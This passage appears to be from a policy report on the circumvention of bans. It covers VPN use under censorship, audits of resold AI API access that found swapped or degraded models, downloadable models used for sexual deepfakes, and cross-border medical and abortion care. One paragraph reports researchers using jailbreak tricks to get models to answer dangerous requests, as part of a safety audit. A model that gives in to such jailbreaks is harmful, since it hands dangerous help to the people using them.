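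They treat 4% as the maximum share of traffic that could have travelled by VPN to banned foreign sites. To estimate a minimum number of users, they started with Google, the foreign service with the most visitors among those Geedge tracked. About 48,000 internet addresses in the region connected to it on an average day. They doubled this to allow for missing data and rounded up to 100,000 people, or 0.4% of the population. They conclude that the true share of VPN users is in the low single digits.

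The conclusion is plausible, but the two limits are weaker than they look. The share of traffic that goes abroad can be much smaller than the share of people who use VPNs. If 20% of the population used VPNs and sent a fifth of their traffic abroad, foreign traffic would still be only 4% of the total. The minimum is also uncertain. Many of the connections to Google carried too little data to load a page, so some of those 48,000 addresses probably belong to people who failed to get through. But the count also leaves out people who used black-market VPNs, because Geedge could not see which sites they visited.

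Fear probably keeps VPN use lower in Xinjiang than elsewhere in China, because the authorities there have severely punished people for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson argue that the rate in the rest of the country could be two or three times as high and still be in single digits, because the same technical controls applied everywhere. The records omit traffic that stayed inside Xinjiang, but including it would only lower the foreign share.

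Batke and Edelson attribute the low use to scarce tools and good domestic substitutes. App stores in mainland China are not allowed to offer unapproved VPNs, and the censorship system looks for traffic that resembles a VPN's and sometimes contacts a suspected server to test it. Lantern, a foreign circumvention tool, had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later. Some of its former users may have moved to the black market, where monthly prices start at about $2 and some sellers serve tens of thousands of customers.

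Domestic apps make foreign services less worth the effort of reaching. One VPN user told researchers that the family chat they had set up on Signal, a foreign messaging app, was hard to keep going because everything else in the family's life happened on the Chinese app WeChat. In the earlier model, the controls raise C, the difficulty of reaching a foreign service, while WeChat raises A, the value of the best lawful alternative.

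However, demand has not disappeared. In late May and June 2023, WhatsApp briefly became easier to reach through one carrier, for unclear reasons, and its user numbers in Xinjiang rose by several orders of magnitude within weeks.

A national rate of a few percent is also compatible with Bao and colleagues' finding that Chinese scientists use ChatGPT heavily. China has more than a billion internet users, so 3% is over 30 million people, and researchers may be heavily overrepresented in that group. People who buy access to a foreign model from a Chinese reseller may not need a VPN.

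### Russia and Myanmar

Russia has also tried to cut off the supply of VPNs, but only after many people had learned to use them. Apple removed VPN apps from its Russian store in 2024 at the communications regulator's demand, and a law in force since September 2025 allows fines for advertising VPNs. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes a more recent government plan for mobile operators to class most VPN traffic as foreign and charge users accordingly. This would make VPNs more expensive to use without the state having to block every one.

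VPN use remains widespread in Russia. CEPA traces this to the first weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the government blocked Instagram and independent news sites but left other platforms open for a time. It says this gave people a chance to learn about VPNs. Many Russians now carry one phone for state services and another with a VPN. The government wants to stop this too, with a register of phones' identification numbers.

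Myanmar provides a rough measure of the effect of a sudden VPN block. The military government had already banned Facebook, so people there needed a VPN to use it. In May 2024, the government began blocking VPNs as well. Human Rights Myanmar's *The Great Firewall of Myanmar* followed 300 important Facebook pages and found that public interactions, such as comments and shares, fell by an average of 30%. It estimates that the pages lost 53 million interactions between June and August. Some of the remaining activity presumably came from people abroad, who needed no VPN, so the fall inside the country may have been larger. People in Myanmar still used Facebook after the block, but much of what they lost access to was news.

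### Proposals to regulate VPNs in democracies

Proposals in democracies are narrower, and most would limit children's access to VPNs or make websites responsible for visitors who use one. PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026) quotes Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, calling VPNs "absolutely a loophole that needs closing". In January 2026, the House of Lords voted to stop VPN companies from serving under-18s. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers a broader power to require specified internet services to restrict children's access, but the ban they announced in June concerns social media and similar services.

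American proposals vary more. Utah's Senate Bill 73, which took effect in May 2026, treats people as being in Utah if they are physically there, whatever location their VPN shows, and bars adult sites from helping them evade age checks. Wisconsin legislators considered making adult sites block VPN users but dropped the idea. Michigan's House Bill 4938, introduced in 2025, would go furthest by requiring internet providers to block circumvention tools.

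The case for such laws is that an easy workaround penalises companies that comply. A site that pays for age checks loses visitors to its foreign rivals, and anyone with a VPN can avoid the checks. Goldsmith's argument also implies that such a law doesn't have to stop every user to be effective, and China's experience suggests that removing easy tools deters many people who wouldn't look for harder ones.

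The harm done by restricting VPNs depends on who has to enforce the rule. A website can often recognise an address that belongs to a VPN company, but it cannot tell where the person using it lives. To be sure of obeying a law like Utah's, it would have to check the age of every visitor who uses a VPN, anywhere in the world, or turn them all away. If internet providers had to block VPNs, they would need to inspect traffic for signs of them, as China's censors do, and could easily block remote workers too. China avoids some of that harm by allowing approved VPNs for business, but the state can almost certainly monitor those.

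An age limit on VPNs is less intrusive, but adults would have to prove their age to a company they are paying to protect their privacy, and that proof could be leaked. Ofcom's report describes a breach at a contractor for the messaging service Discord that may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photographs. Children could also lose a tool that many use for ordinary reasons. In BMG's survey, 19% of those who had used a VPN did so to make public Wi-Fi safer. If only reputable companies checked ages, a determined teenager could switch to an anonymous free VPN whose operator might sell their browsing data.

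If a ban already increases total harm, blocking VPNs can also increase it further. In the earlier invented example, a ban led 20 of every 100 uses to stop and 40 to move to another provider, while 40 carried on. Suppose a VPN block then prevents 30 of those 40 from carrying on, and they split in the same ratio, so 10 stop and 20 move. The break-even value of k, the new provider's harm relative to the old one's, is still 1.5. Total harm falls from 80 to 70 if the two providers are equally harmful (k = 1), but rises from 120 to 130 if the new one is twice as harmful (k = 2).

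## Audits of resold AI access and downloadable models

If a government blocks a service and also the VPNs that reach it, some people will turn to resellers or run a model on their own computers. Whether the public ends up worse off depends partly on k, the harm per use of the substitute relative to the blocked service. One audit of resellers allows a rough calculation of something like k. For models run at home, researchers have counted files and downloads but have little data on users.

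### The market for resold access

Shadow APIs attract people whom a developer doesn't serve, who can't pay in the way it requires, or who want a lower price. Major developers' terms forbid this kind of resale. Buyers can't easily check which model wrote an answer, so a seller can advertise and charge for an expensive model, supply a cheap one and keep the difference. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market, such as the one for used cars, in which only the seller knows the quality of the goods.

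To find the sellers, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. The code for 92 of these papers used a language model's API, and 21 of those 92 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other code that used the same sellers, which led them to more sellers, and repeated this until they found no new ones. They ended with 17 services and 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. This method finds the sellers that researchers use and may miss those that serve ordinary consumers.

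Fifteen of the 17 services hid who ran them, and four had closed by the time the audit was written up.

The researchers tested three sellers, labeled A, E and H, chosen because they were popular, open to the public and offered a wide range of models. Individuals ran A and E, and a registered company ran H. The researchers bought access from each seller to eight models by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 combinations of seller and model, or "endpoints". As a baseline, they sent the same prompts to the developers' own APIs. They ran each performance test three times in late 2025, on models that are now old.

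### Errors on medical questions

The medical test, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. One question was about a patient in labour, bleeding heavily, who asks to leave a hospital that can't handle high-risk pregnancies. In all three runs, the official service correctly answered that the hospital should treat her and transfer her after a written request. All three resold versions answered that the hospital should transfer her only if the benefits outweighed the risks. On a test of legal reasoning, the model scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers.

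The other two models in the medical test did much better. The table shows error rates from the first run of 1,273 questions.

| Model | Errors, official service | Errors, three resellers | Resold errors divided by official errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 16% | 63% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21% | 20–22% | 0.96–1.06 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 27% | 28–30% | 1.04–1.13 |

If every wrong answer did the same harm, k would equal the value in the last column, which is about 3.9 for Gemini-2.5-flash and close to 1 for the other two models. For someone who used all three equally, k would be about 1.8. In the earlier invented example, where a ban broke even at a k of 1.5, a k of 3.9 would nearly double total harm, from 100 to 196, and a k of 1.13 would reduce it to 85.

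These ratios illustrate how k works but do not estimate harm to patients. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one right answer, whereas people describing their own symptoms may leave out an important one. Wrong answers also range from harmless to potentially fatal, and a patient may ignore bad advice or check it with a doctor. Therapy conversations have no answer key, and someone who loses a specialised therapy app may have been using a model that the audit didn't cover.

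The researchers also used known tricks to get the models to answer dangerous requests, and had another model score how harmful the replies were. With one trick, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official service and about 0.67 through the resellers. Although the resold version was nearly four times as error-prone on medical questions, its replies were less harmful on this test, perhaps because a worse model also gives less useful criminal advice.

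### Did buyers get the model they paid for?

Zhang and colleagues also tested each endpoint's identity by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing its replies with those of 60 known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. In tests on models whose identity was known, the method wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the swapped ones. Such errors are too rare to explain the 11 mismatches, although matching a different model does not prove that an endpoint was running it.

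Some of the apparent swaps were bad for the buyer. What A and E sold as GPT-5 resembled a small Chinese model that anyone can download. But failing the test did not always mean a worse product, since four of the 11 failures matched a larger or newer model from the same developer.

Passing the test didn't guarantee a good score either. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three sellers, so a swapped model probably doesn't explain its sharp drop in score on the medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have reduced how much the model reasons before answering, to save money. That would fit the similar scores at all three sellers. However, a second statistical test found no difference between the resold and official answers to competition mathematics problems, where weaker reasoning should have been obvious. That test missed about a fifth of known swaps, so it doesn't rule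 out the explanation.

The researchers also found no relationship between a seller's price and how much accuracy fell across the 24 endpoints, though with so few cases they could have missed a modest one. Buyers therefore can't count on avoiding the extra errors by paying more or by confirming the model's name.

### Why a local copy is harder to control

A company that runs a model on its own computers receives every request, so it can refuse some of them, check users' ages, suspend accounts or show a crisis line. If it publishes the model as a file instead, a user can run a copy at home, where the company can't do any of this. The company also can't fix or withdraw that copy.

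A developer can add a safety filter to a downloadable model, but the user can remove it. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models whose makers advertised them for uses that major hosting sites restrict. Of 1,141 complete models, only 45 included a widely available safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. A developer can also leave sexual images out of the training data, but other people can train the published model further on such images.

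### Counting models for sexual images

People share many models for making sexual images, though the count depends heavily on the definition. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Most were small add-ons that adapt a general image model to one person's appearance. The researchers also labelled by hand about 2,000 models of real people from Civitai and a second site, and found that 96% depicted women. Some targets were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

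The researchers did not generate any images, so these figures count models that could produce sexual images of real people, whether or not anyone used them that way. Civitai's rules banned sexual images of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models that could make them.

Wang and colleagues counted 23,947 models on eight sites up to May 2026. About three-quarters were for sexual or nude images, but only 935 were for depicting real people. Many of the rest imitated copyrighted characters. The total is inflated because it includes copies and versions as separate models, but it also excludes models whose makers didn't advertise their purpose.

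Wang and colleagues then tested 170 of these models and had another AI system score the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on the uses their makers advertised, compared with 3.07 for the general models they were built on. By this measure, deleting every specialised model would leave much of the capability in place. The scores don't measure how well a general model can depict a particular private person, which matters most to a victim.

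### What happened when hosting sites tightened their rules

On 23 April 2025, Civitai introduced stricter content rules. The next day, large numbers of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. Of the models in Wang and colleagues' count that joined the archive in April, 79% arrived that day. Civitai gained almost as many new models of this kind in May (446) as in April (451). By May 2026, the archive still offered access to 997 models that Civitai had removed.

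Civitai later banned models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for AI models of all kinds, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. When journalists asked about such models, Hugging Face invited people to report any that broke its guidelines, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

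The payment firms had thus persuaded one site to change its rules, but not the next one. Wang and colleagues found that the archive stored many of its files on Hugging Face, and they traced 3,820 of these to only 424 accounts. A regulator could still act against the archive by pressing Hugging Face, a well-known company with assets, to close those accounts. Wang and colleagues propose that sites share digital fingerprints of the files they ban. This would catch exact copies, but even a slight change to a file gives it a new fingerprint.

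Australia has already used Hugging Face as a gatekeeper for downloadable models. eSafety (2025) said Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to create child sexual abuse material, including images of real children. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms worldwide to require account holders to take steps to reduce the risks of the models they upload. EducationHQ reports that the company must enforce the terms when it learns of a breach, or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million. The new terms target child sexual abuse and pro-terror material, so they may do little to protect adults depicted in sexual deepfakes.

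Eight months later, the research group AI Forensics examined the most popular "Spaces" on Hugging Face and set up some of its own. Spaces let visitors use a model through a web page without downloading it. The group's report, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual. Most of those sought to undress or sexualise someone, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderation. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that most of the models the researchers tested would produce sexual deepfakes. A member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to ask what checks Hugging Face had made before such tools went public.

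The audit has no earlier figures for comparison, so it cannot show whether Australia's intervention reduced abuse. It does show that people often use downloadable models as online services. Wang and colleagues found two companies that offered 3,930 of the models they counted through an API, with no download needed. Whoever runs the computers for these services can still inspect and refuse requests, so the usual forms of control remain available.

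### How many people run models at home?

Nobody seems to know how many ordinary consumers do this. Hawkins and colleagues think usage figures are unlikely to become available because people run the models privately. Download counts are a poor substitute because an enthusiast may download hundreds of models, and one model can produce any number of images.

Hosted tools probably attract far more people than downloadable models, because someone who can open a working website has little reason to install a model. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that millions of people in the EU still visit nudify sites, and that most of the biggest sites remained accessible in at least two EU countries when the ban took effect.

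The closest evidence on local use comes from 4chan, which has refused to pay Ofcom's fines. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board where people ask others to turn photographs into sexual images. They counted 16,876 requests, three-quarters of them targeting people who were not public figures. At least 22.6% received an answer. Downloadable models appeared to have produced most of the videos and many of the images.

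The people requesting images generally lacked the skill to make them. About a fifth of the 24,105 sexual images and videos that the researchers identified came from 61 regular producers who posted under a name. Most posts were anonymous, so the true number of producers is higher. Even so, a few people with suitable computers can supply many who have none, so a survey of how many people run image models at home would understate how many obtain images this way.

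Some producers charge for their work. Wang and colleagues found one group of 668 models linked to a business that displayed 914 completed commissions. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) studied "bounties" on Civitai, where users offered rewards for custom work. Most bounties were for an add-on model, which the buyer could reuse and share, rather than a single picture.

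### Hardware, skill and quality

Cui and colleagues estimated that a typical image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. They considered the roughly 24 gigabytes needed for video models out of reach for many users. Lack of skill is less of a barrier than it was, because enthusiasts publish guides for beginners. Of the 61 regular producers, 17 also gave others technical advice.

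The loss of quality depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a downloadable model small enough to run on many home computers. The small model scored almost as well on difficult science questions (43% against 45%) but much worse on competition mathematics (3% against 14%). Both models are now old, and the best downloadable models have since come close to the leading commercial ones, but they generally need far more memory than a home computer has.

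Very little evidence exists about people who run AI companions at home. Wang and colleagues found five software projects for sexual chat that used image models they had counted. At least one combined them with a text model whose safety training had been removed, and included a character described as a 17-year-old girl. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed. These models have many uses, so the figure doesn't show how many people treat one as a companion.

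Local models are probably a bigger problem for a ban on sexual images than for a ban on companion chatbots for minors, because one skilled person can make images of hundreds of victims for other people. But a companion chatbot has to keep answering each user, so a teenager would need either a suitable computer and the skill to set up the chatbot, or someone willing to run it for them. Anyone who ran it for many teenagers would become a provider that a regulator could try to find.

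## Patient counts and clinic surveys: medical travel and treatment sent across borders

People crossed borders for medical treatment long before AI chatbots existed, and clinics kept records of them. Many of these patients could lawfully have had the same treatment at home. A Briton might get dental implants in Hungary to save money, or a Canadian might have a hip replaced abroad to avoid a waiting list. Their governments could win them back by lowering prices or shortening waits. Only patients who travel to avoid a ban at home, such as a German woman who goes to Spain for a donated egg because Germany prohibits egg donation, closely resemble people who look abroad for a restricted AI service.

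Worldwide totals for "medical tourism" vary widely and usually mix the two groups. In 2008 the consultancy McKinsey estimated in *Mapping the market for medical travel* that 60,000 to 85,000 people a year went abroad for hospital treatment. The same year, the consultancy Deloitte put the number of Americans alone at 750,000 in *Medical Tourism* and predicted 6 million by 2010. McKinsey counted only people who travelled for treatment and stayed in hospital. Broader counts can include tourists who fall ill, foreigners who live near the hospital, and visitors to spas. No country registers patients as they leave, so most figures come from the hospitals that receive them. These hospitals may count one person's three appointments as three patients and have a commercial reason to report high numbers.

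Fertility clinics keep better records than most, but theirs are also incomplete. In *ART in Europe, 2019*, a compilation of registry data by the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), only 13 countries provided figures on foreign patients. Clinics there reported 33,003 cycles (rounds of treatment) for such patients in 2019, up from 21,792 in 2018. Their information on where patients came from was too incomplete to use. The most common reason for travelling was lower cost, at 43%, while 14% of patients said the treatment was illegal at home. A year earlier the figures were 25% and 21%. Patients' motives probably didn't change that much in a year, so the difference may reflect which clinics answered.

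The law may also matter more than the 14% suggests. Over half of the cycles in 2019 used donated eggs, a treatment that Germany and Switzerland banned. A woman who has to go abroad anyway might give price as her reason because she chose her clinic by price.

### Why fertility patients left home

The best evidence on motives comes from a survey that Shenfield and six colleagues reported in *Cross border reproductive care in six European countries* (2010). Forty-six clinics in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland volunteered to take part. For one month they gave patients from abroad a form asking about themselves, the treatment they wanted and why they had travelled for it. The researchers received 1,230 forms from residents of 49 countries. Italy accounted for 31.8% of the patients, and Germany, the Netherlands and France combined for another 35%.

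| Patients from | Share citing legal reasons | A restriction in force at home at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 80% | Ban on egg donation |
| Norway | 72% | Ban on egg donation |
| Italy | 71% | Ban on donated eggs and sperm |
| France | 65% | No treatment for single women or lesbian couples |
| Sweden | 57% | No treatment for single women |

Among British patients, 34% cited difficulty getting treatment at home, a higher share than for any other nationality. The law may have contributed even to this difficulty, because Britain had limited payments to egg donors and ended their anonymity, which could lengthen the wait for donated eggs.

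The survey reached only people who had already arrived at a foreign clinic, so it can't show how many Italians wanted a banned treatment and stayed at home. The researchers estimated that 11,000 to 14,000 patients a year crossed European borders for fertility treatment, but they extrapolated this from one month of data from clinics that chose to take part.

Italy's Law 40 of 2004 banned donated eggs and sperm. It also limited doctors to creating three embryos per cycle and required them to transfer all the embryos at once. According to *Italian law on medically assisted reproduction*, the number of couples going abroad rose by almost 200% in a single year after the law took effect. At least 4,000 couples went in 2011. Half wanted donor treatment, which was illegal in Italy, but the other half had treatment that was also available at home. Counting every couple as avoiding the law would have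 doubled its apparent effect.

Some infertile couples sued over this law, even though Cohen's "safety valve" might have been expected to protect it, since couples with money could leave. The Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit in 2009 and the ban on donation in April 2014. Italian clinics have since carried out more than 16,000 cycles with donated eggs, according to *Exploring the pros and cons of new approaches for gamete cross-border donation*. Few women in Italy donate eggs, so clinics import frozen ones, and patients who would once have flown to Spain can be treated in Italy.

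Italian law continues to exclude single women and same-sex couples from treatment, and some Italians still go abroad for it. *Cross-border reproductive healthcare attitudes and behaviours among women living in Florence, Italy* found that about a third of the women interviewed knew someone who had sought treatment in another country. It is unclear how far travel has fallen since 2014, because the European registries lack usable data on patients' home countries.

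### Irish patients in England

Abortion statistics are better because doctors in England and Wales must report every abortion to the government, including where the patient lives. The annual statistics therefore count everyone who gave an Irish address. Ireland's constitution banned nearly all abortions from 1983 until voters repealed the ban in May 2018, but from 1992 it also protected the freedom to travel for one. The number of Irish residents in these statistics peaked at 6,673 in 2001 and was 2,879 in 2018. Legal services opened in Ireland in January 2019, and the number fell to 375 that year and has since been about 200 a year. Ireland's usual limit is 12 weeks of pregnancy, so people who are further along may still have to travel abroad.

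Doctors in Ireland reported 6,666 abortions in 2019, more than twice the number of Irish residents treated in England and Wales the year before. The count of travellers had therefore missed much of the demand. Some women had probably given an English friend's address, and others had gone to the Netherlands or ordered pills online. Legalisation may also have helped women who would otherwise have continued their pregnancies.

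It had also given a misleading picture of the trend. Travel to England more than halved between 2001 and 2018 while the ban stayed in force. Better contraception may explain part of the fall, but during those years Women on Web, a group founded by the Dutch doctor Rebecca Gomperts, began to post abortion pills to Ireland after an online consultation. Women had a constitutional right to travel abroad for an abortion, but those who took the pills at home in Ireland risked up to 14 years in prison.

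### From moving the patient to moving the service

The United States has gone through the same change faster and on a larger scale. The Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, and 13 states now ban it at all stages of pregnancy, with limited exceptions. In 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed clinicians to prescribe mifepristone, one of the two drugs in the usual regimen, without an in-person appointment (Michigan Public, 2026). Several states that support abortion access passed shield laws to protect clinicians who prescribe this way to patients in other states. A clinician in Massachusetts can now consult remotely with a patient in Texas and have the pills mailed to her.

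Two organisations count the results. The Guttmacher Institute, which supports legal abortion, collects monthly figures from a sample of providers and uses a statistical model to combine them with data on past caseloads. Its estimates show that patients living in states with total abortion bans are shifting from travel to telehealth.

| Residents of states with total bans | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
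| Travelled to another state | 74,000 | 62,000 |
| Received pills through telehealth | 72,000 | 91,000 |
| Both routes | 146,000 | 153,000 |

Travel from these states is still more than double its level before 2022, but telehealth now accounts for about 60% of the total and has grown by more than travel has fallen. The difference is larger in Texas, where telehealth abortions rose from 12,400 in 2023 to 42,000 in 2025, according to a second report by the Guttmacher Institute. That increase was nearly three times the fall in the number of Texans who travelled, which was just over 10,000.

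Some of these additional patients would probably have found the journey too expensive or too hard to arrange. Others may previously have ordered pills from foreign websites, and neither organisation counts those orders. Clinicians began prescribing under shield laws only in July 2023, so the first figure covers half a year.

Telehealth doesn't always reduce travel. In May 2024, Florida banned abortion after six weeks. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of Floridians who left the state for an abortion rose from about 2,800 to 10,200, and telehealth abortions there rose from 3,400 to 19,700. The ban increased both. It also closed Florida to patients from Alabama, Georgia and other nearby states, which accounts for part of the fall in travel from those states.

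The other count is the Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026). #WeCount asks every known provider for monthly totals, pays those that answer, and estimates totals for the rest. Telehealth's share of American abortions rose from 5% in April 2022 to 29% in December 2025. By then clinicians protected by shield laws were sending pills to 14,870 patients a month, more than half of all telehealth abortions. #WeCount records pills that providers send and can't measure how many people take them. It estimated 22% of abortions in 2025, compared with 11% in earlier years.

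Both organisations arrive at about 1.13 million abortions for 2025. Their agreement makes the clinic figures more credible, but it doesn't show how many abortions both leave out, such as those using pills from informal networks. Mia Steupert of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, told OSV News in an article carried by Angelus News that the data remain incomplete because no federal law requires providers to report. That is true, but incomplete reporting alone is unlikely to have produced so large a shift in one direction.

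Telehealth is a better comparison for AI services than travel is, because the patient stays at home and the provider works lawfully somewhere else, just as a chatbot company in Utah might serve someone in Illinois. In the earlier model, telehealth lowers C, the cost of reaching the service, and the Texan figures suggest that many people respond when C falls. A therapy chatbot lowers it further, because nothing has to go through the post. Telehealth is easier to police in one respect, because abortion clinicians have names, licences and addresses, so Texas knows whom to sue. Zhang and colleagues could not establish as much about most sellers of shadow APIs.

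### How prosecutors and courts have responded

Knowing the provider's name has not helped Texas much, because states with shield laws withhold the help they would normally give another state. Eight states protect clinicians wherever the patient is: California, Colorado, Maine, Massachusetts, New York, Rhode Island, Vermont and Washington. Their officials may refuse to hand over a clinician, gather evidence or enforce a judgment. Guttmacher counts seven states that also let providers put the clinic's name on the pill bottle instead of the prescriber's, so an investigator who finds the bottle may not learn whom to charge.

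Louisiana and Texas have brought criminal charges and civil claims against doctors in New York and California, and officials in the doctors' states have refused to cooperate, according to ABC News' *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court* (2026). In 2025, a Texas court ordered a New York doctor, Margaret Carpenter, to pay more than $100,000, but a New York county clerk declined to register the judgment. In January 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom refused to extradite a doctor to Louisiana. The US Constitution requires states to return people who have fled from justice in another state, but this doesn't apply to a doctor who was never in Louisiana, so the governor can decide.

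The shield therefore depends on the governor's politics. Fortiér (2026), in *Lawmakers Look To Make Abortion Shield Laws Less Dependent on Who's Governor*, reported that the Republican candidate to succeed Newsom had promised to grant such requests. A bill before the state legislature that July would have required governors to refuse them.

Enforcement in the home jurisdiction depends on politics too. On 20 November 2026, the departing attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, dropped two suits against out-of-state providers, one of them against Gomperts and a California doctor, Remy Coeytaux. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas drops abortion pill lawsuits against out-of-state medical providers* (2026) reports that his elected successor had already promised not to bring such cases. But House Bill 7, a 2025 Texas law, also lets private citizens sue people who send pills into the state. A man in Galveston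 County is suing Coeytaux separately, and a new attorney general can't withdraw his case. If he wins, a California court could still treat the award as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

States with bans have therefore begun to challenge the shield laws and federal rules. On 30 September 2026, Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana asked the Supreme Court to hear a case against California, Massachusetts and New York. The same day, the three states also sued 30 providers for false advertising and other alleged misconduct. The Louisiana Department of Justice's *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* argues that shield laws violate the equal sovereignty of the states by protecting people who break other states' laws. The Court can hear disputes between states directly but rarely does. Mary Ziegler, a law professor, told reporters that the three states would have a stronger case if they had first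 asked the highest court of one of the defendant states to make its officials cooperate.

Louisiana is also suing the FDA to end telehealth prescriptions of mifepristone and allow only medical facilities to dispense it, according to Associated Press' *Pills are keeping abortion accessible even where it's banned* (2026). In May 2026 the Supreme Court kept the drug available on existing terms while the case continues. KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026) places the case within a wider conflict between states that ban abortion and states that protect it. In September, appeals court judges questioned whether the FDA's rule harmed Louisiana directly enough for the state to sue, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*.

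If Louisiana won, it would gain more than it could from any suit against a doctor, because the FDA's rule covers the whole country. A win would also restrict patients in states where abortion is legal. The effect would be limited, though, because clinicians could still mail misoprostol, the other drug in the regimen, which ends most early pregnancies on its own but is less effective than the two together. For a ban on AI therapy, the equivalent would be a national rule for app stores, which would bind every provider that depends on them but leave general chatbots available as a substitute.

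### People who could not leave

Travel costs money, so access to treatment elsewhere depends partly on income. Pennings (2009), the bioethicist who defends people's freedom to seek treatment abroad, included equity of access among the ethical problems of fertility travel. In the United States, charities help some patients with travel costs. In 2025, members of the National Network of Abortion Funds gave almost $15 million for transport, lodging and similar costs to more than 25,000 people, an average of a little under $600 each. Funds often have to pause their help when money runs short.

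The number of additional births gives some idea of how many people found no way around the bans. Bell and colleagues (2025), in *US Abortion Bans and Fertility*, compared births in 14 states with the number expected from earlier trends and from states without bans. They estimated that the bans led to about 22,000 additional births by the end of 2023, an increase of 1.7%. The increase was larger among women without a college degree and women on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. A ban that many people get around can therefore still stop many others, most often those with the least money. The study period ended just as telehealth under shield laws was starting, so the effect may be smaller now.

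Telehealth removes most of the cost but not every barrier. Many services accept patients only up to 11 to 14 weeks of pregnancy, and some people don't know about the option. A Floridian under 18 who can't involve a parent has to travel at least as far as Washington, DC, for an in-person abortion, because the states in between require parental notification. Lack of awareness and age checks are likely to exclude more people from a cheap AI service than price does.

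### Complications and care at home

Patients who come home with a problem usually see a local doctor. The clearest evidence of how this works under a ban comes from Women on Web's records from Ireland and Northern Ireland. *Self reported outcomes and adverse events after medical abortion through online telemedicine* (Aiken et al., 2017) covers 1,000 women who took the group's abortion pills between 2010 and 2012. Nearly 95% ended the pregnancy without surgery. Seven women needed a blood transfusion, and none was reported to have died. Ninety-three had a symptom for which the group's instructions told them to see a doctor, and almost all of them did, although abortion was a crime in both places. The outcomes are self-reported, and about 30% of the women sent pills never replied, so the true rate of complications could be higher.

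The main argument for treating returning patients like anyone else is that a patient who expects a penalty may delay seeking care or hide what she took, and either makes treatment more dangerous. Penalties also make it harder for the regulator to learn that a particular foreign provider is hurting people, because doctors' records are one of the few sources of that information. Ireland accepted this reasoning while its abortion ban was in force, and funded free medical check-ups and counselling for women who had had abortions abroad.

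Professional bodies have taken a similar view of fertility travel. According to *Attitudes toward Regulations of Reproductive Care in the European Union*, an ESHRE task force recommended that countries loosen their rules so that fewer patients need to travel, and that patients receive safe treatment wherever they go. An American ethics committee agreed that foreign patients deserve the same standard of care, but found no duty to warn them about legal risks, so patients may return home unaware of those risks.

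In 2024 Italy made it a crime for Italians to use a surrogate mother abroad, even where surrogacy is legal, which is the kind of law Cohen defends. But in 2025 its Constitutional Court ruled that when two women have a child in Italy after fertility treatment abroad, both can be the legal parents. The court was concerned with the child, who had not chosen to avoid Italian law.

Critics object that penalty-free care subsidises avoidance of domestic law. Britain limits how many embryos a clinic may transfer at once, because triplets are often born early and need intensive care, but some foreign clinics transfer more. At one London hospital, McKelvey and colleagues (2009) found that about a quarter of women carrying triplets or more had conceived after fertility treatment abroad. The foreign clinics kept their fees while the National Health Service paid for the resulting care, so taxpayers who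 accepted the British limit, or could not afford treatment abroad, helped pay for the risks taken by people who had avoided it.

The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but refusing care would be a poor deterrent. Suppose 2% of travellers need treatment afterwards, and refusing it would do each of them 50 units of harm. Refusal then adds only one unit to the expected harm of a trip. That would keep hardly anyone at home, and the 2% would bear all the harm. A government could treat emergencies free of charge and bill patients for non-urgent repairs, which would recover some money without endangering anyone. Charging the foreign clinic would be fairer still, but a clinic with no assets in the country can ignore the bill, just as most of the websites Ofcom has fined have ignored their fines.

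## Case series and court records: travel for assisted dying

Fewer people travel abroad to die than to have fertility treatment or an abortion, but their journeys leave better records. Switzerland, the main destination, investigates every assisted suicide, and the traveller's own country may investigate anyone who accompanied them. "Assisted dying" covers both assisted suicide, in which the patient takes the final step with help from others, and euthanasia, in which a doctor takes it.

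### Why Switzerland accepts foreigners

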